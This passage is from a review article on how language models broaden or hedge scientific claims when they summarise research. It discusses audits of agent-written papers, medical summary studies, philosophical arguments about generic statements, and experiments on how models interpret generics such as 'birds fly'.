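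This audit measured lost scope more directly than the 2025 test did. Peters and Chin-Yee would have coded "Label noise lowers the accuracy of logistic regression" as generalized because it is in the present tense. The auditors objected to the wider category, "linear classifiers". The claim may well be true of linear classifiers in general, but the study couldn't show that.

The sample is small. Five errors in 178 sentences is 2.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 6%. That interval treats the sentences as independent, and it is probably too narrow because they come from only five papers on three tasks. The two human raters overlapped on only one paper, and the table leaves out the one claim in it that they disagreed about. Nguyen and Bagci didn't have them audit any papers by human authors, so we can't tell whether the agents overreached more than researchers do.

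ScientistCrew's extra checks didn't prevent overreach. Its two papers had three overreaching sentences in total, compared with two in the single agent's papers on the same tasks. The checking agent passed a sentence about linear classifiers after matching it to a correct ledger entry about logistic regression.

In another test, the same agent had caught all six exaggerated claims that Nguyen and Bagci planted, including one that a non-significant difference was significant. Those were easier to spot because they contradicted the results or described work nobody had done.

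Nguyen and Bagci then changed the ledger to also list what a study had not tested, such as "linear classifiers" when it had tested only logistic regression. On the same five papers, the new version caught four of the five overreaching sentences, up from three, and wrongly flagged 21 of the 173 acceptable ones, down from 24. But they wrote the new rules after seeing the errors, so the improvement may not carry over to other papers.

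### Fewer hedges in machine-learning abstracts

Researchers also use language models to edit their own papers, which could change published abstracts. In *SciZoom*, Jang, Lee and Choi (2026) collected 44,946 papers from four machine-learning conferences between 2020 and 2025. They compared the abstracts of the 16,754 submitted before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with those of the 28,192 submitted later.

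Hedges such as "may", "might", "suggest" and "likely" fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The average abstract had 177 words in both periods, so this is a drop from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four. Assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" stayed almost the same, at 9.29 and 9.25 per 1,000 words.

This measures whether hedges were dropped. An abstract can lose "may" without broadening its claim to more systems.

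There are some reasons to suspect that language models contributed to the decline in hedging. Hedging fell by 31.1% at NeurIPS and 20.7% at ICLR, the two conferences with papers from before and after ChatGPT, so a changing mix of conferences can't explain the decline. Stock phrases also spread after ChatGPT's release. "Existing methods often", for example, became about ten times as common. Jang and colleagues add that assertive words didn't increase as hedges fell, as they should have if the field's norms had simply become bolder. This argument is weak, since an author can make a claim bolder by deleting "may" without adding a word like "outperform".

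The comparison doesn't show that models removed the hedges, because there is no record of which abstracts a model had edited. NeurIPS also nearly doubled in size between 2021 and 2025, and its newer papers may differ in topics and authors. Two averages can't show whether hedging was already declining before ChatGPT.

The size of the decline is another reason for doubt. Jang and colleagues cite an estimate that language models had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If that share applied to all the later papers, and the other abstracts had as many hedges as before, the models would have had to remove practically every hedge from the abstracts they modified, which is hard to believe. Either machine learning researchers used models much more than the estimate suggests, which is possible, or something else contributed to the decline.

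Comparing drafts before and after a model edited them would be a much better test. With the existing data, researchers could check whether abstracts containing the new stock phrases have fewer hedges than others from the same year.

### Summaries of medical research

The 2025 test found the most broadening in medicine. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 completed clinical trials on cancer, mental health and type 2 diabetes. For each trial, each model wrote three summaries, one each for doctors, patients and payers (the organisations that decide which treatments to cover), for a total of 1,800.

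The models worked from trial registry entries, which gave the results but not a published paper's conclusion. The prompts told them to use only what was in the entry and to acknowledge missing data. The temperature was 0.

One person rated 51 of the summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. The summaries scored lowest on unsupported claims, with an average of 1.55, and next lowest on factual accuracy, with 2.29. An average of 1.55 means that at least 45% of the summaries received the lowest score for unsupported claims, and more if any received a 3.

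But this category covers unsupported claims in general, so we can't tell from the score how often the models broadened a result. Saying that a drug works for all adults when the trial included only people under 65 would count, and so would adding a correct explanation of how the drug works. There were also only about six rated summaries for each combination of model and audience.

Williams then tested whether retrieval would help. For each trial, the system added ten related abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research, to the prompt. A small language model estimated the probability that the registry entry implied each sentence of the summary. The average probability rose by 0.0125 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of sentences with a probability above 0.5 rose by 0.0130, or about one more sentence in every 77.

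With 1,800 pairs of summaries, even such a small gain was statistically significant. But the automatic scores had almost no correlation with human ratings of unsupported claims (−0.06), so the gain isn't evidence that retrieval reduced such claims.

Models did much better on a different task in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026). They answered questions about research papers on microbes that may cause cancer, and the researchers compared their answers with experts' answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced no hallucinations or distortions in 75 answers each. Two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, produced 2 and 7, respectively.

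This study also measured distortion in general, and even zero errors in 75 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. A more serious problem is that in 67 of its 75 answers, GPT-5 left out something the experts had included, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 68. If a model reported a result but left out the age limit, the claim could become broader, yet the study might count this as an omission and not as a distortion.

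*RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) checked whether claims in plain-language health summaries had support in the source abstract, but did not score scope separately. GPT-5.2 both wrote and judged summaries. Its ordinary ones scored 0.976 out of 1 for support, and those it tailored to individual readers scored lower.

### Which models and tasks remain untested

| Task | Newest models tested | What the researchers measured |
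|---|---|---|
| Summarising one abstract or article | ChatGPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others from March 2025 | Generics, present tense and recommendations |
| Writing reports from many sources | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini Deep Research | Scope and certainty together |
| Writing papers from raw results | Claude agents | Scope |
| Editing machine-learning abstracts | Unknown | Hedges |
| Summarising trial registry entries | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Unsupported claims in general |
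| Answering questions about papers | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Distortions in general |
| Writing plain-language health summaries | GPT-5.2 | Support in the source abstract |

The largest gap in the evidence is in medicine. The newer studies that look at scope are mostly about computer science, while the newer medical studies count all kinds of unsupported claims or distortions together. Evidence from research reports and AI-written papers suggests that newer models probably still broaden claims. But nobody has measured how often they do it when summarising a single clinical study, so we can't say whether they do it more or less than ChatGPT-4o did in March 2025.

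## When is a broader summary an error?

We can check a summary for fidelity, meaning that its claims agree with those in the source text, and for warrant, meaning that the evidence supports claims of that scope, whatever the source text says. Because there are two standards, we can't measure how often models make mistakes just by counting how often they broaden claims.

Peters and Chin-Yee measured only how faithful the summaries were to the original texts. They did not check whether the conclusions in those texts were justified. They also accept that generalizing is a normal part of science when the evidence supports it.

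### Four combinations

A summary can meet both standards, only one, or neither. The table uses morvanil, the invented migraine drug, for two of the cases. The free will example comes from the experimental philosophy article mentioned earlier, whose participants were all American.

| Source text | Summary | Agrees with the source? | Supported by evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of participants on morvanil had at least halved their migraine days, compared with 40% on placebo | The same figures | Yes | Yes |
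| People see free will as incompatible with determinism | People see free will as incompatible with determinism | Yes | No |
| In this trial, fewer patients on the statin had heart attacks | Statins reduce heart attacks | No | Yes |
| 60% of participants on morvanil had at least halved their migraine days, compared with 40% on placebo | Morvanil helps most people with migraine | No | No |

In the free will example, the authors made the mistake. A model that repeats it has done what the user asked but still misleads the reader. Such mistakes are unlikely to be rare, since few of the medical authors whose articles Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee reviewed gave any reason for extending their results to other countries.

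A model could also correct the source's claim by writing that "the American participants saw free will as incompatible with determinism". That version has better support than the original, but Peters and Chin-Yee would count it as an undergeneralization because it is narrower.

The statin summary goes beyond its source but is consistent with a large body of other research. Peters and colleagues accept that what a model has learned from the literature can sometimes justify a broader reading. They add that a generic claim can mislead even when the result is robust, because it leaves out differences between people and circumstances.

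Real summaries can be harder to classify. One abstract in the 2025 test reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, "was superior to placebo" at controlling blood sugar in young people with type 2 diabetes. It specified two weekly doses and a 26-week period, and noted that the drug had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option", which leaves out the doses, the period and the comparison with placebo. The conclusion that Peters and Chin-Yee quote from the abstract doesn't mention safety.

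LLaMA's summary is clearly unfaithful to its source. Peters and Chin-Yee also warn that changes like this could lead doctors to use unsafe treatments. But that depends on whether dulaglutide is unsafe for some of these patients, and they collected no evidence about that.

### What does someone who asks for a summary want?

Peters and Chin-Yee argue that if a user asks only for a summary, any change in the scope of the text's claims is a fault. The user wants to know what the authors concluded, and the authors may have avoided a broader claim because they lacked the evidence for it. Someone who reads only the summary can't tell which conclusions the model has extended.

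Fidelity matters even more when people combine several summaries. Suppose a doctor reads a model's summaries of five statin trials, and the model has strengthened each conclusion using what it learned from the other four. The doctor will think that five studies independently established the general claim, and will count the same evidence several times. If a sixth trial found no benefit and the model moved that trial's conclusion towards the consensus, the summary would hide the result the doctor most needed to see.

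The argument is weaker when the user wants findings interpreted rather than summarised, for example when someone pastes in an abstract and asks "what does this mean for me?" Peters and Chin-Yee recognise that members of the public often want to know what a result means for them now, not just what happened to the people in the sample.

Grawitch thinks even a plain summary should interpret the research. Readers use summaries to make sense of findings, and scientists do the same in their discussion sections when they connect results to other studies and speculate about mechanisms. Many of the changes Peters and Chin-Yee counted as overgeneralizations are milder than what scientists routinely write in those sections, especially in the social sciences. In Grawitch's view, Peters and Chin-Yee judge summaries by the standard of abstracts, which scientists keep short, cautious and easy to defend,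 so some of the overgeneralizations they found reflect a difference between genres.

But the study also used full articles as source texts. Grawitch describes that test as a comparison with expert summaries from NEJM Journal Watch. The researchers also compared the models' summaries with the articles, including their discussion sections, and the summaries were still much more likely than the articles to contain a generalized conclusion.

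The expert summaries are also evidence that summarising doesn't require much broadening. Their writers had to make the research useful to busy doctors, yet the summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. Grawitch considers these summaries too narrow a benchmark, and a summary for the general public might well need more interpretation than one for doctors.

Grawitch's best point is that the test can't separate exaggeration from reasonable inference. A change from "was associated" to "is associated" counts the same as an added claim that a treatment works. Grawitch therefore reads the paper as a study of how closely summaries follow a text, not as a diagnosis of "epistemic distortion". That reading fits how Peters and Chin-Yee defined overgeneralization, although their warnings about harm to patients go beyond that definition. Grawitch also notes that, as is usual in discussion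 sections, they draw conclusions about model development and risk that go beyond their comparisons of wording.

Grawitch's self-described anecdotal check of two later models adds little to this argument. Grawitch tested only one article, Peters and Chin-Yee's own, which contains recommendations and present-tense conclusions such as "our results indicate a strong bias". Under their study's rules, the article would already count as generalized, so no summary of it could be an overgeneralization.

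### Are abstracts really so cautious?

Grawitch's description fits only some of the abstracts in the 2025 test, since most of those from multidisciplinary journals already had a generalized conclusion. The objection still applies to the medical abstracts, which provide most of the evidence of broadening.

Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used GPT-OSS 120B, a downloadable model from OpenAI, to assess 14,149 articles from eight MDPI journals. The model rated how strongly the authors claimed their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions, on a scale from 1 to 10. In six of the journals, the discussion had the lowest average, and either the abstract or the conclusions had the highest. The three averages were similar in the other two journals, which cover the humanities and social sciences.

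This may be compatible with Grawitch's description of discussions as the place where scientists go beyond their abstracts, because Thelwall measured the strength of claims and Grawitch is mainly concerned with their scope. "Morvanil may also help people with other kinds of headache" is a weaker claim than "morvanil reduced migraine days in adults with frequent migraine", but a broader one. A discussion full of sentences with "may" could get a low score from Thelwall's model and still be as speculative as Grawitch says.

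The ratings also have weaknesses. Thelwall did not compare them with human judgments, reasoning that the study was about how models interpret papers. However, the model was given the whole article and rated all three parts in one answer, so we don't know how it would have interpreted the abstract alone. In seven of the eight journals, more than half of the articles were excluded for lacking a complete set of scores, often because they had no separate discussion or conclusions section. MDPI's journals may also differ from the leading medical journals that Peters and Chin-Yee used.

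Thelwall is concerned that models often have access only to the abstract because the rest of the paper is behind a paywall. If the abstract states a result more strongly than the discussion does, a summary can match the abstract and still overstate the paper's finding.

### What are generics good for?

Grawitch defends broader summaries by appealing to what readers want from them. Some philosophers defend generics themselves, but their arguments don't apply equally to every summary. A generic may be reasonable after many studies but premature after one.

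According to Lemeire, scientists have several reasons to use generics with one another. When physicists write that "sound waves carry gravitational mass", they signal that sound waves are a useful category for their field. They can describe how properties are related without counting cases, and use five words instead of a long account of forces and conditions. They can also agree that sound waves carry mass before anyone knows the exact conditions required.

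These benefits depend on readers knowing the field. Lemeire warns that a novice who reads "Americans overestimate social class mobility" may think it means that most Americans do, when the researchers meant that Americans do on average. Even experts may sometimes read generics in the everyday way. Generics can also encourage scientists to treat a category as more uniform than it is. In one set of psychology papers that Lemeire mentions, 94% sampled only people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, yet many papers in the field draw conclusions about "people".

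Lemeire's argument does little to justify adding a generic to a model's summary of one study, particularly for a lay reader. Writing "infants" instead of "the infants in this study" implies a judgment about which category the finding belongs to. If the researchers who ran the study didn't make that judgment, the model shouldn't add it.

The argument is stronger for a summary of many studies. Suppose ten trials of morvanil all showed a benefit, but its size and the group that gained most varied between trials. "Morvanil reduces migraine days" would accurately state the shared finding, although a reader from outside the field would also need to know how the results differed.

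Bowker thinks the main danger is that people will use a generic to answer a question the speaker never considered. In April 2020, Daniel Koch of the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health told a press conference that "children are not infectious". He was explaining why grandparents could hug their grandchildren during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some news outlets took this to mean that children can't pass on the virus, and others that they rarely do.

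Bowker argues that the difference doesn't matter much for the question about hugging, because either reading supports the decision. Bowker admits that someone could dispute this, since even a small risk might be too great. But people also quoted Koch in discussions about reopening schools, where the difference matters a great deal. If children never transmit the virus, schools don't need to stay closed to stop them spreading it, but if they transmit it only rarely, large numbers of children mixing at school could still cause too many infections.

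Bowker suggests that "children with COVID-19 pose a low risk to their grandparents" would have been safer wording. This is still a generic, but readers would find it hard to mistake for an answer about schools.

We can turn Bowker's argument into a test for summaries by checking whether the weakest and strongest plausible readings of the generic give the same answer to the reader's question. "Morvanil reduces migraine days" is good enough for a researcher who wants to know whether the drug deserves a larger trial, because the answer is probably yes whether it helps some patients or nearly all of them. But a patient who wants to know whether the drug is likely to work for them would get a different answer from each reading.

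Generic claims are risky in summaries of one study because readers often have broader questions than the researchers did. The morvanil trial compared the drug with a placebo over 12 weeks in adults under 56. A parent might use the generic claim to decide whether a teenager should take morvanil, or a doctor might use it to choose between morvanil and an older drug, but the trial can't settle either question.

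Someone summarising many studies often has a decision in mind and can word a generic claim to suit it. A user may even tell a chatbot what the decision is. But people can still copy the sentence into another debate, as they did with Koch's sentence.

Bowker doesn't recommend replacing every generic with a quantified claim. The generic "people with disease X develop disease Y" implies a connection between the two diseases, while "most people with disease X develop disease Y" could be true just because most people in the population develop Y.

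Careful wording could also make readers underestimate a finding. DeJesus and colleagues found that readers rated findings as more important when they were worded generically, and worried that generics lead people to overestimate research. Bowker points out that readers of the qualified versions may instead have underestimated it. The ratings alone can't show which is true, because that depends on how well the evidence supported each finding.

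Benjamin Chin-Yee, the haematologist who co-wrote the 2025 study, is stricter about medicine. In *Generalizations in Clinical Trials* (2023), he recommends avoiding generics about treatments in public contexts, including clinical trials and medical research more generally, because people are so likely to misinterpret them. He says doctors can use them in private conversations with patients, but only carefully. In a private conversation, the doctor can check what the patient has understood and correct any mistake.

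Chin-Yee's rule is easy to apply to a summary of one trial, which can report what happened to the participants without claiming that "morvanil reduces migraine days". The rule seems too strict for a summary of many trials. It would exclude "statins reduce cardiovascular events" however strong the evidence became, although a writer could often replace that sentence with something more useful, such as the size of the reduction in different groups of patients.

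Chatbot summaries don't fit neatly into either of Chin-Yee's contexts. The user is in a private conversation and can ask follow-up questions. But the same model summarises research for a huge number of people and may never check whether they have understood.

Generics can also help doctors diagnose patients. Dutta (2024), in *Clinical reasoning and generics*, defends statements such as "diabetes leads to chronic kidney disease", which sounds true even though about two thirds of people with diabetes never develop the disease. Similarly, 80–90% of lifelong smokers never get lung cancer, but a doctor who remembers that "smokers develop lung cancer" is more likely to consider it when a smoker has a cough. The doctor doesn't need to think cancer is probable, because good diagnosis involves considering unlikely explanations if they are dangerous enough.

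This is a better defence of warnings than of claims about benefits. If a doctor takes a rare danger too seriously, the result may be one extra question or test. A doctor who expects too much of a drug may prescribe it instead of a better one. Warnings can do harm too, for example if a patient reads "morvanil causes liver damage" and stops taking a drug that was helping. After a single trial, that sentence might also rest on one or two cases that the drug didn't cause. A pattern across many studies would be much better evidence for it.

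None of these arguments justifies presenting a generic as the authors' own conclusion when they wrote something narrower.

### Who is making the claim?

DeepSeek's summary of the weight-loss surgery paper began "The study concluded that bariatric surgery is associated with" a lower incidence of cancer. Peters and Chin-Yee counted this as a generalized conclusion. But in their 2026 survey with three other researchers, they used "bare generic" for a sentence without an opening such as "the study found that", and classified sentences beginning "the study suggests that" as hedged claims.

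The two studies had different purposes, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Peters and Chin-Yee also explained in 2025 that they considered hedged generalizations a problem because the original authors might have avoided even those for lack of evidence. But the 2025 rates include sentences that would fall in a different category from bare generics in the 2026 survey.

Such sentences may be common. Peters and Chin-Yee published nine randomly selected examples of overgeneralization. Seven attribute the claim to the study, its results or its findings, and four of those use "suggest" or "suggests". The two exceptions are ChatGPT-4o's sentence about gestational diabetes and one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet that begins "The key takeaway is that".

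If ChatGPT-4o's 48 overgeneralizations had attributions at the same rate as the nine examples, seven in nine, only about 11 would be bare generics. But nine examples from several models are far too few for a reliable estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the share with an attribution is about 40% to 97%. A summary with one attributed sentence may also have a bare generic elsewhere.

Whether attributed claims should count as errors depends on the standard. Attribution makes a claim easier to support, because "the study concluded that morvanil prevents migraines" can be true even if morvanil doesn't prevent them. It also shows the reader that the claim comes from a single study.

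Attribution can make an error of fidelity worse. For example, DeepSeek added the claim that the procedure to restore blood flow in the leg is effective, and introduced it with "The study concluded that". Without those words, a reader might have taken the claim as DeepSeek's own interpretation, but with them the sentence misreports the study's conclusion. The change from "was" to "is" in the surgery summary is much less serious, since people often switch to the present tense when they report a conclusion.

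The choice of verb matters too, because only some attributions express doubt. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite 397 scientific findings, both as plain paraphrases and in the style of *The New York Times*. Another model judged whether each version sounded more or less certain than the original.

A Claude 4.5 model changed the level of certainty in 48% of its paraphrases and 75% of its news versions, and a Gemini 3.1 model did so in 60% and 75%. The changes went in both directions, but most of the five models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to increase certainty as to reduce it. Belem and colleagues noticed that the Claude and Gemini news versions often used openings such as "Researchers have" with strong verbs such as "discovered", and dropped the original hedges. GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept phrases like "We find", and it changed the level of certainty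 less often, in 38% of paraphrases and 44% of news versions.

The study measured certainty, not scope, but it shows that attributing a claim to a source doesn't always hedge it. For example, "Researchers have discovered that morvanil reduces migraine days" sounds more confident than "morvanil may reduce migraine days".

The 26–73% in the 2025 study is therefore not the share of summaries with bare generics or unwarranted claims. The share with unwarranted claims could be lower, because other research may have supported some of the broader conclusions well. It could also be higher, because repeating an unwarranted conclusion from an abstract didn't count as an error. When a medical abstract already had a generalized conclusion, ChatGPT-4o's summary usually had one too, and nobody checked whether the evidence supported these conclusions.

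The coders applied the same criteria to the original abstracts and the summaries, so leaving out attributed claims would lower the count for both, and the gap between them could shrink or grow. Peters and Chin-Yee have posted online every generalized conclusion they identified, so other researchers could separate the bare generics from the attributed claims and recalculate the rates without generating new summaries.

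## How do language models interpret generics?

A model could treat "ducks lay eggs" as "all ducks lay eggs", as "most ducks lay eggs" or as something looser that allows for male ducks. Researchers have tested this mainly with sentences about animals, so the results are only indirect evidence about sentences like "statins reduce cardiovascular events".

### From "ducks lay eggs" to "all ducks lay eggs"

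In 2022, Sello Ralethe and Jan Buys reported that language models, like people, tend to wrongly infer "all ducks lay eggs" from "ducks lay eggs". But they also counted it as a mistake when a model inferred "some ducks lay eggs" from the generic. Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues object in *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization* (2024) that "some ducks lay eggs" is true.

One study used language models to generate about 370,000 examples and exceptions for some 17,000 generics. For "birds can fly", a sparrow is an example, and a penguin or a bird with a broken wing is an exception. The models tested tended to accept the "all" version of a generic, such as "all birds can fly", and showing them exceptions did not entirely stop this. They also inferred that a particular bird could fly from the fact that birds can, but they were less consistent in changing their answer when given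 a counterexample.

The exceptions to a generic depend on which word the speaker stresses. A penguin is an exception to "birds can fly". But if someone says "BIRDS can fly" to correct a child who thinks squirrels can, the exceptions are other flying animals, such as bats. Written summaries rarely mark stress, so "morvanil reduces migraine days" could also suggest to some readers that other migraine drugs don't.

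### Tweety the penguin

The standard example in research on exceptions is a bird called Tweety. Classical logic has no generics, so we first have to translate "birds fly", usually as "all birds fly". In classical logic, adding a premise also never removes a conclusion. Default reasoning allows us to conclude from "birds fly" that Tweety flies, and to withdraw that conclusion if we learn that Tweety is an unusual bird.

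Suppose a model learns that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird. It then learns that Tweety is a penguin, that all penguins are birds and that penguins don't fly. Polly is another bird, about which the model has no other information.

| What the model knows | Possible conclusion | Classical logic, with "all birds fly" | Default reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds fly, and Tweety is a bird | Tweety flies | Valid | Reasonable |
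| The facts about penguins as well | Tweety flies | Still valid | Withdrawn |
| The facts about penguins as well | Tweety doesn't fly | Also valid | Reasonable |
| The facts about penguins as well | Polly flies | Valid | Reasonable |
| The facts about penguins as well | "Birds fly" is false | Valid | Doesn't follow |

In classical logic, adding the premise that Tweety is a penguin makes the premises contradict each other, and any statement follows from a contradiction. The only sensible fix is to give up "all birds fly", but then we can no longer conclude that Polly flies. In default reasoning, the more specific rule about penguins overrides the one about birds for Tweety, and "birds fly" still applies to Polly.

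*Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova, 2024) tested whether models still accept a generic after hearing about an exception. Reasoning is "nonmonotonic" if new information can remove a conclusion. The study used seven open models of modest size, including Llama-2-13b, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. Each prompt looked like a chat in which the model had already agreed that birds fly. The next message mentioned that penguins don't fly and asked again whether "birds fly" was true.

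One set of items used everyday generics and had 1,245 to 2,244 pairs per model, depending on how many generics the model had accepted at the start. The other had 260 abstract pairs, such as "Birds have property P" and "Eagles do not have property P".

Every model agreed with the generics less often when given exceptions. On the abstract items, agreement fell to zero for four of the seven models. Leidinger and colleagues describe this as in line with human default reasoning, but they say in their introduction that people keep believing that birds fly after learning about penguins, while a classical reasoner would stop. The models' answers were therefore closer to the classical pattern.

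These responses may not reflect any kind of logic, though, because agreement also fell after supporting examples, such as "owls fly", and after irrelevant ones, such as "hoes can be used to cut grass". On the abstract items, Mixtral still agreed with fewer than 10% of the generics after a supporting example, and five models still agreed with fewer than 20% after an irrelevant one. Only OpenHermes, a version of Mistral-7B with extra training on code, still agreed with more than 85% on both sets after irrelevant examples. In some of these tests, Llama-2, Starling and Mixtral even stopped agreeing with "stimulants can be used to treat ADHD".

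A simpler explanation is that the models treated the repeated question as a sign that their first answer was wrong. Starling was one of the five models that did badly with irrelevant examples on the abstract items, yet it gave mostly consistent answers when the researchers left out the earlier exchange. The abstract items are also odd because nobody knows whether birds have property P, so "no" is a reasonable answer if the only evidence is that eagles don't.

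### Which quantifier fits best?

Questions can influence a model's answers, so some researchers look at its probabilities instead. In *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024) put "all", "most" or "some" in front of a generic and measured which word made the rest of the sentence easiest for the model to predict.

The measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a token. Suppose a model gives "stripes" a probability of 50% after "all tigers have", 40% after "most tigers have" and 10% after "some tigers have". The surprisals are 0.69, 0.92 and 2.30, so "all" fits best because its surprisal is lowest. If the property spans several tokens, the researchers average the tokens' surprisals.

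They collected 2,873 sentences from web pages and Reddit, 970 of them generics, and tested three Mistral models. The best fit was "all" for about 40% of the generics, "most" for another 40% or so, and "some" for about 18%. The "some" group included "plastics bind heavy metals" but few of the generics about dangerous properties that philosophers usually discuss, such as "mosquitoes carry malaria".

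The method has some support, because when the researchers removed the quantifier from a sentence, the original word was usually the best fit. But surprisal measures how predictable a wording makes the ending, not whether the sentence is true. Writers may use "all" mainly for textbook facts, whose endings are easy to guess, so "all" could fit a generic that has exceptions. Cilleruelo Calderón and others argued in a later paper that no single quantifier preserves a generic's meaning, according to *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

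Context mattered more for generics than for quantified sentences. The researchers measured how often the models rated a generic's original wording, with no quantifier, as the best fit. This rate rose by about 20% when the input included the preceding 20 tokens, roughly one sentence. Adding text from unrelated documents didn't help. A test that presents "statins reduce cardiovascular events" alone may therefore not show how a model interprets that sentence at the end of a paragraph about one trial.

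### Does the word "all" make a difference?

The largest study of default reasoning is *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025). It tested 28 models from 2023 and 2024 on problems based on 20 patterns of inference, including the one about Tweety the penguin. Each pattern had 20 versions with real categories, and many had another 20 with invented ones such as "zarpies". In a typical problem, the model was given "Dogs have a tail" and "David is a dog" and had to judge whether we can "defeasibly infer" (infer while allowing for exceptions) that David has a tail. Guessing would score 50%.

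On the 15 least controversial patterns, Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0% and one version of GPT-4 93.5%. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku were close to chance. The best models therefore did much better at this kind of reasoning than Leidinger and colleagues' results might suggest, although the two studies tested different things.

Asking models to explain their reasoning before answering often made them less accurate. Among the 18 models that scored above 75% without this instruction, accuracy fell by an average of 11 percentage points when it was added. Three older models, Yi Chat 34B and two versions of Llama 2, accounted for more than half of the total loss, and without them the average drop was under 6 points. Both versions of GPT-4o became more accurate with the instruction.

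In some of the explanations, a model reads a generic as a claim about every member of a group. GPT-4 wrote that "Snerfs are happy" implies that all snerfs are happy, although its final answer to that question was correct. Gemini 1.5 Flash was told that hummingbirds drink nectar, that Frank is a hummingbird who doesn't, and that Henry is another hummingbird. It answered that we can't infer that Henry drinks nectar, because Frank had weakened the rule. This is a mistake because generics allow exceptions, so we can still infer by default that Henry drinks nectar.

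Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested the difference between generics and "all" more directly by asking models whether a conclusion "deductively follows" from a generic, and then whether it follows from the same sentence with "all" added. "Dogs have a tail" doesn't entail that a dog named David has one, since David could be an exception, but "all dogs have a tail" does. The table shows how often the 28 models answered "yes" on average. The middle column is calculated from the published accuracy rates.

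| Pattern | Generic, allowing exceptions (correct answer: yes) | Generic, deductive (no) | "All", deductive (yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds fly; Tweety is a bird; so Tweety flies | 81% | 75% | 75% |
| Birds fly; Tweety doesn't fly; so Tweety isn't a bird | 80% | 66% | 69% |
| The first pattern plus an irrelevant fact about Tweety | 76% | 69% | 68% |
| The first pattern plus an irrelevant generic | 73% | 70% | 65% |

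Adding "all" made almost no difference. The other four patterns in this test include an exception, which contradicts an "all" premise, so their results are harder to interpret.

These figures fit the idea that models read generics as universals, but they also fit a general tendency to answer "yes" to plausible inferences, as Kirkpatrick and Sterken acknowledge. Many people would probably answer "yes" too, since "deductively" is a technical word, but the researchers didn't test human participants. The averages include the weakest models, so they don't show how well Claude 3 Opus made the distinction.

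A high score on the default-reasoning problems would not make a model safe with medical findings, because the problems test whether a model can reason from a generic, not whether the generic should have been stated. In one of the patterns, the correct answer is to infer "white birds fly" from "birds fly". The same step leads from "morvanil reduces migraine days" to "morvanil reduces migraine days in teenagers", though the morvanil trial included no teenagers. The inference is reasonable if we know nothing else, but someone who has read the trial knows its age limits.

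### Bears and the T9 hormone

*Bears, all bears, and some bears* (Padmanabhan, Song and Misra, 2026) repeated a 2002 experiment in which Susan Gelman and colleagues told children and adults that "all bears", "bears" or "some bears" had a new property. The participants were most likely to expect another bear to have the property after hearing "all bears", less likely after the generic "bears", and least likely after "some bears".

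The new study first screened ten models that can process both pictures and text. The models had to recognise objects in photographs and answer simple questions about "all" and "some", such as whether all the blocks on a table were red. Several often answered "no" even when every block was red. Only two models, the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, did well enough on both tests to continue.

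The main experiment used 100 categories, half of them living things, and ten made-up properties. A typical prompt told the model that all bears have the T9 hormone and asked whether one particular bear has it. In one version a photograph showed the bear, and in another the question was about "my bear". The researchers measured how probable "yes" was compared with "no". For both models, as for people, "yes" was most favored after statements with "all", followed by generics and then statements with "some".

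The researchers also examined the 8-billion-parameter model's internal states, the numbers it computes while it processes a sentence. In the middle layers, the states for "every bear is daxable" were close to those for "all bears are daxable", and the states for "a bear is daxable" were close to those for "bears are daxable". So the model was grouping the sentences by more than their wording, but this doesn't show that it used those groups to answer the questions.

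This seems to contradict the finding that "all" made no difference. Newer models may be better at distinguishing "all" from a generic, but the measurements also differ. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 95% after "all" and 75% after a generic, it will answer "yes" both times. The difference would appear in Padmanabhan and colleagues' probabilities but not in Kirkpatrick and Sterken's single-word answers. Nobody has given the same questions to old and new models and scored them both ways.

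The bear experiment also didn't include "most", so it can't show whether the two models treat a generic as meaning "most". Ratings of real generics are better evidence on that question.

### What makes a model accept a generic?

Abassy and colleagues asked 12 models to rate generics from −3 (definitely reject) to +3 (definitely accept). Six were small open models, four were larger models, including GPT-4.1, and two were reasoning models from 2026, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash. The models rated 84 generics that people had rated in a 2022 study by Soo Hyun Ryu and colleagues, and 732 of the generics that Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues had collected.

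Ryu's team had found that two things affect whether people accept a generic about a property. One is prevalence (P), how likely a duck is to lay eggs, from 0 to 100. The other is cue validity (C), how likely an egg-laying bird is to be a duck, from −3 to +3. Their formula for acceptability is:

−1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC

The last term makes cue validity matter less as prevalence rises. Raising cue validity from −1 to +1 adds about 1.9 points to the rating at a prevalence of 20, but only about 0.7 at a prevalence of 80. High cue validity can therefore make "mosquitoes carry malaria" acceptable even though few mosquitoes carry it.

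The models broadly followed the same pattern, though less clearly. Prevalence and cue validity explained 55% of the variation in people's ratings of these items, but only 3–42% of the variation in the models' ratings.

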